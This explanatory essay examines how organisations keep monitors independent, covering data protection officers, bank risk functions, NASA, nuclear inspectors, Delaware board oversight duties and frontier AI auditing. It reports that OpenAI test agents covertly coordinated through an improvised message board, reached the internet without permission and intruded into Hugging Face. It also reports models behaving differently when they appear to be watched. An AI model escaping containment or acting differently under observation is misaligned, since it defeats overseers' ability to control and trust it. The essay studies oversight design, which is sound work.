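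Data protection regulators have fined companies whose data protection officers had conflicting duties. In 2020 the Belgian authority fined the telecoms company Proximus €50,000 because its officer also headed compliance, risk management and audit, and so had to check decisions made in his own departments. In 2022 Berlin's authority announced a fine of €525,000 against an online retailer's subsidiary because its officer was also managing director of two companies that processed the data he was supposed to oversee. A bank that saved money by making its head of lending technology the part-time head of monitoring would create the same conflict of interest.

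An employer can get around the protection against dismissal by giving another reason. When the German manufacturer Leistritz dismissed its data protection officer in 2018, it said it was reorganising and would outsource the work. German law is stricter than the GDPR and lets employers dismiss such an officer only for a serious reason. In 2022 the EU's highest court accepted the German rule, but added that a country must not prevent employers from removing an officer who lacks the skills for the job or does not do it properly.

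Under EU banking law, a bank cannot remove the head of its risk function without prior approval from the board members who supervise management. The chief executive has to explain the dismissal beforehand to people who can refuse it, which is more practical than asking a judge to work out the chief executive's motives afterwards. The rule covers only the head of the function, so an analyst who objects to a launch would need a similar right within the bank, perhaps to a review by someone outside her reporting line.

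### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it is for outsiders to establish why a company dismissed someone. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details of the violations.

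The researchers gave their account in a letter to the company's safety oversight groups and in posts online. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the intrusion into Hugging Face, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced models open to monitoring. According to the letter, he carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

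The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because Korbak could have been doing his job and still have shared something that a policy prohibited. A company also needs to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, particularly when those secrets might help someone break into other companies' systems. A rule like the one for data protection officers would not settle the case by itself, because the parties disagree about whether what he did was part of his job.

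The researchers also said they feared that the dismissals had made employees less willing to disagree openly. This could happen whichever account is right, because colleagues who cannot see the evidence have to guess how risky it is to speak up. The bank's analyst would do better to object if she put her chance of losing the bonus at 10%, but if news of a colleague's dismissal raised her estimate to 20%, she would do better to keep quiet.

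OpenAI could have reduced this risk by giving the staff who dealt with METR a written list of what they might share and letting them talk freely within it. It could also have asked someone independent of the managers involved, such as a board committee, to review the evidence before the dismissals and state publicly whether the evidence supported them. The reviewer could have confirmed a breach of policy without revealing the secret. Whistleblower protection laws may help after a dismissal, but a court case can take years, and colleagues decide within days how careful to be.

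### Keeping monitors close to the work

The protections described so far all put some distance between monitors and the people they check, and that distance has drawbacks. An analyst who sits in the lending department can overhear that the vendor is about to change its model, while one who sits two floors up might only read about it in a report the following month. Product staff may also stop telling an analyst things if they see her mainly as someone who stops launches, and they are more likely to take advice from someone who has helped them fix a problem.

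NASA's experience with Boeing's Starliner capsule shows the risk of an overseer knowing too little. In 2024 the capsule's thrusters failed as it carried two astronauts to the International Space Station, and the crew temporarily lost full control. NASA later brought the capsule home empty, and the astronauts waited more than eight months in orbit. The agency puts the cost to the government at about $200 million. *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) quotes NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, on the investigation's findings. NASA had bought the flights under a contract that gave it a limited role in development, which left it without the knowledge "required to confidently certify a human-rated spacecraft".

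Isaacman also said that "programmatic advocacy exceeded reasonable bounds", meaning that people who wanted the programme to succeed had pushed too hard. NASA had reorganised two decades earlier to prevent this. Starliner supports both sides of the argument, because NASA needed people who knew more about the capsule and people whom the programme's supporters could not push aside.

Some organisations try to keep monitors both close to the work and independent by placing them inside it while someone else pays them. NASA's technical authorities now work within programmes and projects but receive separate funding, according to a presentation published by the National Academies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long kept inspectors on its own payroll at nuclear plants full time. It normally moves them after seven years at most, so that they don't become too attached to the people they inspect.

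After the Columbia accident, NASA also set up a separate pool of specialists, the NASA Engineering and Safety Center (NESC). When somebody doubts an answer from a programme's own engineers, the centre can repeat the calculation or run a new test. NASA's *2025 NESC Technical Update* reports that the centre was still independently testing and assessing high-risk projects in the 2025 financial year.

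The bank could similarly seat two of its monitoring staff in the lending department and divide the decisions about them as follows.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Where they sit and which meetings they attend | Head of lending, who must include them in meetings about changes to the product |
| Which cases they read and which tests they run | The monitoring team |
| Pay, bonus and promotion | Chief risk officer |
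| The team's annual budget | The board, on the chief risk officer's estimate |
| Dismissal | Chief risk officer, after a review by someone outside both departments |
| Their next job, after two years | Chief risk officer, who promises them one outside lending |

The promise of another job matters because an analyst who hopes to stay in lending will want the head of lending to like her. Moving people also costs money. If each newcomer needs three months out of twenty-four to learn the work, the bank loses an eighth of two analysts' time, worth about £20,000 a year, or 5% of the team's budget.

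Analysts who sit with the lending staff may still come to share their views, even if nobody in lending can influence their pay. The bank can check for this by planting the same wrongful refusals in the samples reviewed by these analysts and by those who stayed in the risk function, then comparing how many each group catches. If the analysts in lending caught 9 of 20 planted cases in the first month and the others caught 14, the difference could easily be luck. If the totals after five months were 45 and 70 out of 100, the bank would have good reason to move the analysts' desks out of lending.

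## The board and the power to stop a system

An analyst whose bonus no longer depends on the head of lending can report a fault freely, but the product keeps refusing people until somebody with authority stops it. On 1 August 2012, a botched software update at the American trading firm Knight Capital bought and sold shares by mistake, losing the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Before the market opened, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Nobody acted on them, because nobody was responsible for treating them as warnings, and the firm had no clear instructions on when to disconnect the system.

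### From a warning to a decision

Suppose the bank's monitoring team notices on a Monday that refusals among parents returning from leave have doubled. A workable procedure might look like this:

| Step | Who acts | Deadline | What they write down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | The analyst tells the head of monitoring and the accountable executive at the same time | Monday evening | The evidence, and how likely a real fault is |
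| Pause | The head of monitoring or the executive, either one alone | Tuesday evening | The time, the reason, and who will handle the applications |
| Restart, or overrule a request to pause | The chief risk officer and two colleagues who have no lending target | Thursday evening | Each person's vote, and their answer to the evidence |
| Appeal | The chair of the board's risk committee | The following Monday | The decision and the reason for it |

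The analyst tells two people at once so that neither can hold back the warning. Missed deadlines also need a consequence, because otherwise a manager could prevent a pause by not answering. The bank could make the pause start automatically if nobody has replied by Tuesday evening.

A pause could send only the red cases from returning parents to an analyst and let other lending continue. About 40 returning parents apply each day, and the product is now refusing half of them. Reviewing those 20 cases at ten minutes each would take an analyst under three and a half hours a day. The bank could let any member of the team start this kind of pause, because a mistaken warning would do the bank very little harm.

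Whoever makes the final decision has to see any objections to it. On the night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch in 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against launching in the cold. Their managers withdrew the advice after pressure from NASA. The commission that investigated the disaster found that the officials who gave the final approval did not know that the engineers had objected. An approval form that includes the analyst's original evidence, and keeps it attached until the final approver signs, would make a similar failure less likely.

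### One person or a committee

A person deciding whether to pause has to compare two possible mistakes. Suppose a real fault costs the bank and its customers £20,000 a day and, if nobody stops it, runs for another 25 days until the monthly report exposes it. Missing it therefore costs £500,000. A needless pause lasts two days and costs £40,000. If p is the chance that the fault is real, pausing is worthwhile when

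p × £500,000 > (1 − p) × £40,000, and so p > 7.4%

The analyst who was 30% sure the new version was faulty should therefore have got the pause she wanted, even though she was probably wrong.

Who decides whether to stop a system affects how often real faults are missed and how often the system is stopped over a false warning. In a hypothetical example, the team raises 20 warnings a year, of which four are real. Each reviewer recognises a real fault 80% of the time and mistakes a false warning for a real one 20% of the time. One person can act the same day, while a committee takes five days to meet.

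| Who can pause the product | Real faults missed per year | Needless pauses per year | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named person | 0.8 | 3.2 | £528,000 |
| Any one of three people | 0.03 | 7.8 | £328,000 |
| Two of three, in committee | 0.4 | 1.7 | £633,000 |
| All three, in committee | 2.0 | 0.1 | £1.19 million |

The two-of-three committee makes fewer mistakes overall than one person and would cost only £275,000 a year if it could meet immediately. The five-day wait for a meeting adds £358,000 to that, because real faults keep doing damage in the meantime.

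These results depend on how much a needless pause costs. If each one cost £150,000 instead of £40,000, the two-of-three committee would be the cheapest choice despite its delay. The calculation also assumes that the three people judge independently. If they all read the same misleading report, they will probably make the same mistake, and the committee will be little better than one person.

A sensible compromise is to let any one of several people stop the product and require a committee to restart it. The committee still has to act quickly, because if it took five days rather than two to lift a needless pause, the arrangement's yearly cost would rise from £328,000 to about £797,000.

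People must also feel safe using the power to stop a system. On Toyota's assembly lines, any worker who sees a problem can pull a cord to call a team leader. The line stops only if the two of them cannot fix the problem before the car reaches the end of the work station. Most pulls therefore cause almost no disruption, and a worker who pulls the cord by mistake has little to explain.

Speed matters more for AI agents than for loans. The intrusion into Hugging Face lasted roughly two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, a lawsuit against OpenAI. A committee that needed five days to meet would have met after the intrusion ended. The board is responsible for making sure that someone on duty has the authority to stop an agent and keeps their job after a false alarm.

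### What directors owe under Delaware law

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, so Delaware's courts decide what their directors must do to monitor the company. The main rule comes from the 1996 *Caremark* case. Caremark, a healthcare company, had paid about $250 million over claims that it made illegal payments to doctors, and its shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. The judge wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to have a system that brings them information about whether the company is obeying the law.

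In 2006 the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that directors can breach their duty of oversight either by failing to set up any reporting system or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring the information it produces. In 2023 a Delaware judge held that executives have a similar duty to watch for serious problems in their own areas and report them upwards.

Shareholders usually lose these cases. They have to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job, and carelessness is not enough. They need specific facts to show this before they can question anyone under oath, so they depend largely on minutes and board papers requested from the company. Directors can also usually point to some kind of reporting system, since almost every large company has one.

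A failed shareholder suit over the software company SolarWinds shows how little oversight directors may need to exercise to avoid liability. In 2020 the company disclosed that hackers had hidden malicious code in its updates, which as many as 18,000 customers had installed. The board had assigned cybersecurity to two committees, which then told the full board nothing about it for about two years. A judge dismissed the case in 2022. He thought the oversight was poor but found no evidence of bad faith, and the shareholders had not shown that the directors let the company break the law.

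In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a suit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, which made only ice cream. In 2015 the company's products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Inspectors had been finding problems at its plants for years, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss the subject, and its minutes showed no sign that the directors had heard about the inspections. The directors argued that the company was subject to food safety rules and that managers kept them informed about operations in general. The court held that this was not a board-level system for monitoring the one risk that could destroy the company.

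In 2021 another Delaware judge allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and managers decided when to tell directors about it. According to the complaint, the board treated the first crash mainly as a publicity problem and left the aircraft flying until after the second. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

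Both suits settled before trial, so neither court found the directors liable. But in each case, people had died from a failure in the company's main product, and the directors had left safety to managers and regulators. The written record also helped the shareholders because it showed that the board had received no regular information about safety.

A frontier developer that lets its agents break into other companies has arguably failed at something as central to its business as food safety is to an ice cream maker's. Its shareholders could sue on that basis, but *SolarWinds* suggests that a board with a functioning safety committee would have a good chance of getting the case dismissed. Any money the shareholders won would also go to the company, not the victims. *Caremark* therefore gives directors a strong reason to set up a reporting system but a weaker reason to make sure it works well.

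### Board safety bodies at AI companies

OpenAI has the most explicit power to stop a system. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the company, and the foundation board's Safety and Security Committee can control safety procedures and halt model releases, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). This arrangement was part of the agreement under which the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, thinks the agreement's most important term is that the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety and security.

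The committee's independence is limited. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a condition that at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, stay off the company's board. OpenAI met this condition in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, when the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board and the committee. He and the chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sit only on the foundation's board. The other nine directors sit on both boards, as the critics' website *OpenAI Report Card* points out. A director who has voted for a launch date at the company may find it awkward to question that date at the foundation.

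In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that outsiders should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee is hard to judge by that standard. It has the final say on releases, but Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents when Christiano joined, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026).

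OpenAI has held models back. In August 2026 it paused some work on its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities (Constantin, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, 2026). In September it decided not to release a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The company's own researchers had raised concerns that led to that decision, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). Escalation should work this way, but this example does not show what the committee would do if executives wanted to go ahead.

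The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust cannot stop a release themselves. They own no shares in the company, but the trust holds a special class of stock that lets them elect a majority of the board. To stop a release, they would have to elect directors willing to overrule or replace the chief executive, which could take weeks or months. The publicly known uses of the trust's power are appointments, including that of Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. By spring 2026 its appointees made up a majority of the board. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

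Google's safety framework relies on internal councils of staff and executives to review dangerous capabilities. Council members may know more about the models than any outside director, but they report to the people who set the launch dates. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace any director who opposes him.

OpenAI's history shows how a board's formal power can fail in practice. In November 2023 its nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal right to do this, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. Directors who want to stop a major release would likewise need to persuade at least some staff and investors that they have good reasons, which is difficult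 if the directors have not been receiving evidence all along.

### The ignored warnings at OpenAI

Months before the Hugging Face incident, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) bases its account on messages its reporters saw. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no new security measures. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that some staff had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

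*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the article, quotes the reply from OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri. He said the company takes every safety report and concern seriously, has internal channels for raising them, and acts promptly when outside researchers report vulnerabilities. He also said OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development and recognised that it needed to improve its security faster.

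An internal channel would not have solved this problem, because the two employees had already warned top executives. Those executives were also trying to meet a release date, so they were in the same position as a head of lending who decides whether to pause her own product. OpenAI staff told the *Times* that the president, Greg Brockman, and the head of information security, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman was not deeply involved.

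More specific warnings followed. OpenAI's own technical report, which Sabin (2026) summarises in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, describes two:

- In late May, an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board to communicate, and found that some had reached the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity. Staff on call traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network, and decided that the test did not need to stop.

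The intrusion into Hugging Face happened in July. OpenAI wrote that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier.

The failure in June was different from the one with the emails. The monitoring tool worked and the alert reached people who could act on it within the day, but they misjudged it. Perhaps they didn't know what the other team had seen in May. A log that showed both events together would have made the second look much more serious. A rule could also have removed the need for their judgement, for example by stopping any test in which an agent reaches the internet without permission until somebody outside the testing team approves a restart. OpenAI has since promised to centralise its response to incidents, which might at least bring such signals to the same people.

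All of these warnings look better in hindsight than they did at the time. A company of OpenAI's size receives many complaints about security, and reporters rarely write about the ones that aren't followed by an incident. But executives could have justified a delay without believing that the employees were right. If a breakout would be ten times as bad as an unnecessary delay, a one-in-eleven chance of a breakout is enough to justify delaying. A written answer would have shown whether anyone had made that comparison.

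California's complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. The state is suing the foundation as well as the company, so a court may examine what the safety committee knew. Delaware, which approved the restructuring in 2025, has also served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, according to Baker (2026) in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*.

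The incident also shows a weakness in any power that covers only releases. The model that did most of the damage was an internal research model that OpenAI was testing, so a board that first hears about a model when executives propose to launch it would have heard too late. OpenAI's committee can also control safety procedures, so it could require approval before staff test a model with its safeguards switched off.

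### What the accord's board committee adds

In the White House accord, each company promised an independent board committee, which should let monitors reach the board without going through the executives whose work they check. That would be a real change at a company where safety staff report only to management. It adds less at OpenAI, which already had such a committee when its executives dismissed the two employees' concerns.

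The accord does not give the committee the power to stop anything. It also does not require companies to forward to the committee warnings that executives have rejected, and the two employees needed such a requirement. A committee that meets four times a year and reads management's summary could comply and never hear of a case like theirs. Each company could fix this by letting the head of the monitoring team call the committee's chair directly and letting the chair order a pause until the committee meets.

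"Independent" is also ambiguous. Stock exchange rules generally treat a director as independent if she has no significant business or family ties to the company, but such a director at Meta would still owe her seat to Zuckerberg's votes. The trustees who choose most of Anthropic's directors are better protected in this respect, because they have no shares and no controlling owner appoints them.

The committee may have more effect through Delaware law than through the accord. Having one will help directors answer the charge that they had no reporting system. But once monitors and auditors send it written reports, directors will find it harder to say they did not know. If an auditor tells the committee in March that agents can escape from a test environment, and the minutes show that the directors moved on to the next item, shareholders suing over a breakout in July would have evidence that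 plaintiffs in such cases usually lack.

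## Outside auditors and who pays them

A board committee can question the company's managers and monitoring team, but the company employs all of them. An external auditor is not an employee, but her opinion is useful only if she has seen enough to form one and is financially secure enough to give an unwelcome one.

### What an audit of an AI developer examines

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for such audits. The auditor would check whether the company's statements about safety and security are true, and judge its systems and practices against the law, industry practice and the company's own policies. The audit would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or sabotage of models and data, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence.

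Suppose the vendor of the lending product hires an auditor, who runs 10,000 test applications and finds no bias against parents on leave. She may be right about what she tested and wrong about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, and describe four ways to make it:

- The auditor examines the best-behaved product, while the vendor sells one bank a special version that she never sees.
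- The vendor changes the settings after the test, for example by connecting a new source of data.
- Each part is safe alone but not in combination. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may carry it out in small steps once it can use other software.
- The public product is secure, but the computers that store the model are not, and a thief could run a stolen copy without its safeguards.

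An audit of OpenAI's released products would have missed the internal research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. An auditor should therefore examine the whole company, including its models, computing hardware, and decision-making. Unexplained use of the hardware may be a sign of an undisclosed training run.

The bank's auditor can test the lending product but cannot examine the general-purpose model inside it. On this view, her audit is fully credible only if someone has audited that model too. One audit of the developer could also cost less than having forty banks each pay for a partial review of the same model.

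### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels to distinguish audit reports by how much time and access the auditor had. An auditor could report no serious problem after either three weeks with a test account or three years with access to everything.

| Level | What the auditor sees | Time and rough cost | What she can find | What she cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
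| 1: limited | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; some internal documents; a few key staff | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Some of the models' internal workings; samples of training logs; incident records; staff from several departments | Months; $1 million or more | Carelessness; cherry-picked test results; rules that staff ignore | Problems in anything she did not sample; long-running concealment |
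| 3: high | All models in full, records of computing power, and any decision she wants to examine | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring systems |
| 4: very high | Also tamper-evident records from the hardware, and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Ways of cheating that nobody has thought of |

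At Levels 1 and 2, the auditor assumes the company is not trying to fool her. The authors recommend Level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026, they considered Level 3 very difficult and Level 4 infeasible. They call their cost figures highly uncertain, but even the largest would be minor for a company that spends billions on computing. Several authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments and would gain if developers bought more of them.

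The levels describe what an auditor has seen, not what anyone can conclude from it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra worries that discussion of auditing is more advanced than the science behind it. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control, and companies rarely make standard claims that an outsider could prove true or false. An auditor with complete access can find out whether staff followed the release procedure, but may still be unable to tell a trustworthy model from one that has learnt to do well in tests.

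Models may even behave differently depending on who is auditing them. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that in August 2026 the nonprofit lab Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample what a model does when it does not detect that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that random samples do not help anyone anticipate new problems. An auditor probably needs both samples and tests, as the bank's monitoring team does.

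### When the audited company pays

In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there. A partner who refused to sign Enron's accounts would have put that $52 million a year at risk. Andersen approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt, and Enron collapsed in 2001.

Payment by the client can distort results even if every auditor is honest. Suppose the lending product is a borderline case that 30% of competent auditors would approve. If the vendor can sound out k of them before it hires one, the chance of finding at least one who would approve is

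1 − 0.7^k

That is 30% with one auditor, 66% with three and 83% with five. Each auditor is sincere, but the public reads only the opinion the vendor chose to buy.

An early standard for AI evaluators, AEF-1, forbids payment that depends on the result. Brundage and colleagues think this is not enough, because an auditor may still want the company's next contract. They would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company, make people wait before moving between developers and auditors, and standardise contracts so that companies cannot shop around. They also want auditors not to depend on any one client. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's revenue, which is hard to meet in such a small industry. If a firm's only clients were the six companies that signed the White House accord, and all paid the same, each would supply 17% of its revenue.

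An auditor that takes no money from AI companies can still depend on them. METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face intrusion, says it accepts no funding from frontier developers. But it cannot do its work without access, and a developer that disliked its findings could withdraw that access.

### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from factory chimneys in the Indian state of Gujarat. Polluting plants there had to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year trial with the regulator at 473 plants and published the results in 2013. About half the plants carried on as before. For the rest, picked at random, the researchers changed the rules:

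- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements, a procedure called a back-check.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

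Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from recruiting better auditors. The plants also polluted less, by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, with the largest cuts at the worst polluters.

The trial shows that a package of fairly simple rules can turn a largely fictional audit into a useful one, but the researchers changed payment, assignment and checking together, so it cannot show which change mattered most.

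A financial regulator could copy most of it for lending products by charging every vendor a fee, assigning the auditors, and having a second team repeat some of the paired test applications. If a repeat costs £40,000 and the regulator checks one audit in five, this adds £8,000 to the average audit. An auditor who copies the vendor's own results instead of running the test also saves £40,000. If she has a one-in-five chance of being caught, copying is profitable unless being caught would cost her more than £200,000. A ban of a few years would probably cost her more than that.

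The design is harder to apply to a frontier developer. Two careful teams could disagree about whether a model is likely to deceive people, whereas two engineers measuring the same chimney should get similar numbers. It would therefore be hard to tell from a back-check whether an auditor was lazy or had diligently reached a different view. Random assignment also needs a pool of interchangeable auditors, and few organisations can examine a frontier model. Finally, Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or have its electricity cut off, but a company that receives a bad report under the White House accord faces no penalty.

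Central payment is the easiest part to transfer, because a common fund would work even with only a few auditors. Back-checks could cover the more factual claims, such as a score on a hacking test or the computing power used in a training run.

### Public overseers, resident inspectors and peers

After Enron, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which let companies go on paying their auditors but created a public body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), to oversee the auditors. The PCAOB inspects the firms that audit listed companies and can fine or ban them. The act also stopped auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and gave independent directors the job of hiring auditors.

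PCAOB staff found that in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023, the auditor lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion. They select some audits because they are risky, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors whose governments let the PCAOB inspect them with those whose governments refused. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its controls.

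Inspections work less well when the auditor knows which files the inspectors will open. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. One source was a PCAOB employee who wanted a job at KPMG. The firm later paid a $50 million penalty.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relies more on its own resident inspectors, usually at least two at each plant. The plant must give them an office and immediate access, and its employees may not warn colleagues that an inspector is on the way. Industry fees cover most of the NRC's budget, but a plant cannot choose its inspector or withhold the fee after a bad report. Companies can therefore fund their own inspections without much conflict of interest if the law sets the fee.

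Even on site, inspectors could miss serious problems. Davis-Besse had resident inspectors while acid was eating through its reactor lid, and NRC staff had seen signs of the leak without realising what they meant.

Nuclear companies also inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other plants, evaluate and grade each plant roughly every two years. The reports stay confidential, which encourages frankness. But chief executives learn how their plants compare, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premiums.

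INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but this peer pressure had little effect. In 1987 the NRC discovered that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. After the shutdown, INPO repeated its criticism in a letter to the owner's board, which helped to force out the company's leaders. INPO had understood the problem early, but it needed the support of a regulator that could close the plant.

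| Model | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who can impose consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial audit with a public overseer | Independent directors of the audited company | The audited company | The overseer can ban the auditor; a separate regulator can penalise the company |
| Resident inspectors | The regulator | Plants, through compulsory fees | The regulator can shut the plant |
| Nuclear peer review | The industry's institute | Member companies | Peers and insurers |
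| Gujarat trial | Chance | A central fund | The regulator can close the plant |

### The proposals of 2026

Brundage and colleagues favour a body like the PCAOB for AI, a nonprofit with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Nobody oversees the auditors promised in the White House accord. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of an assurance firm points out that the accord does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but she is right that two companies could keep the same promise with very different audits.

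In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared this to the supervisors that regulators station inside banks. The comparison is incomplete because a bank cannot remove its supervisors, whereas Anthropic invited its evaluators and could end the arrangement.

OpenAI and Anthropic assessed each other's systems in 2025, a small precedent for peer review in AI. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that Elon Musk has suggested American and Chinese labs review each other's models, which some consider unlikely because the companies compete so fiercely. When INPO began, most American nuclear operators were regional monopolies that had little reason to fear losing customers to a visiting engineer's company, whereas an AI researcher who inspects a rival's training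 methods might learn something worth billions of dollars.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that work on a standards body was under way, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

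The AI safety organization that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are working to set up would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, and certify auditors. Its working group has not decided whether it should also test models itself, according to 李's Chinese-language report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The US Commerce Department's testing centre already does some of this work, but some members of the group doubt that it has the resources to keep up. At first the plan would probably not cover Meta or most developers of open models. Critics fear that the founders' standards could become a barrier to competitors.

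*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the planned body is modeled on FINRA, the self-regulator for American brokerage firms. FINRA is private, but firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join, a government agency approves its rules, and it can expel members. The companies have not set out any enforcement powers for the AI body. They had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

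Without such powers, the new authority would resemble INPO without the NRC. It could still be useful, since common standards would make it harder to shop around for a lenient auditor. But its founders would help decide who is fit to audit them, so outsiders would have good reason to ask for a say in the certification rules.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, raised the company's rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. "Misalignment" here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The report supports the rating by arguing, among other things, that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed,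 and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from less severe misalignment.

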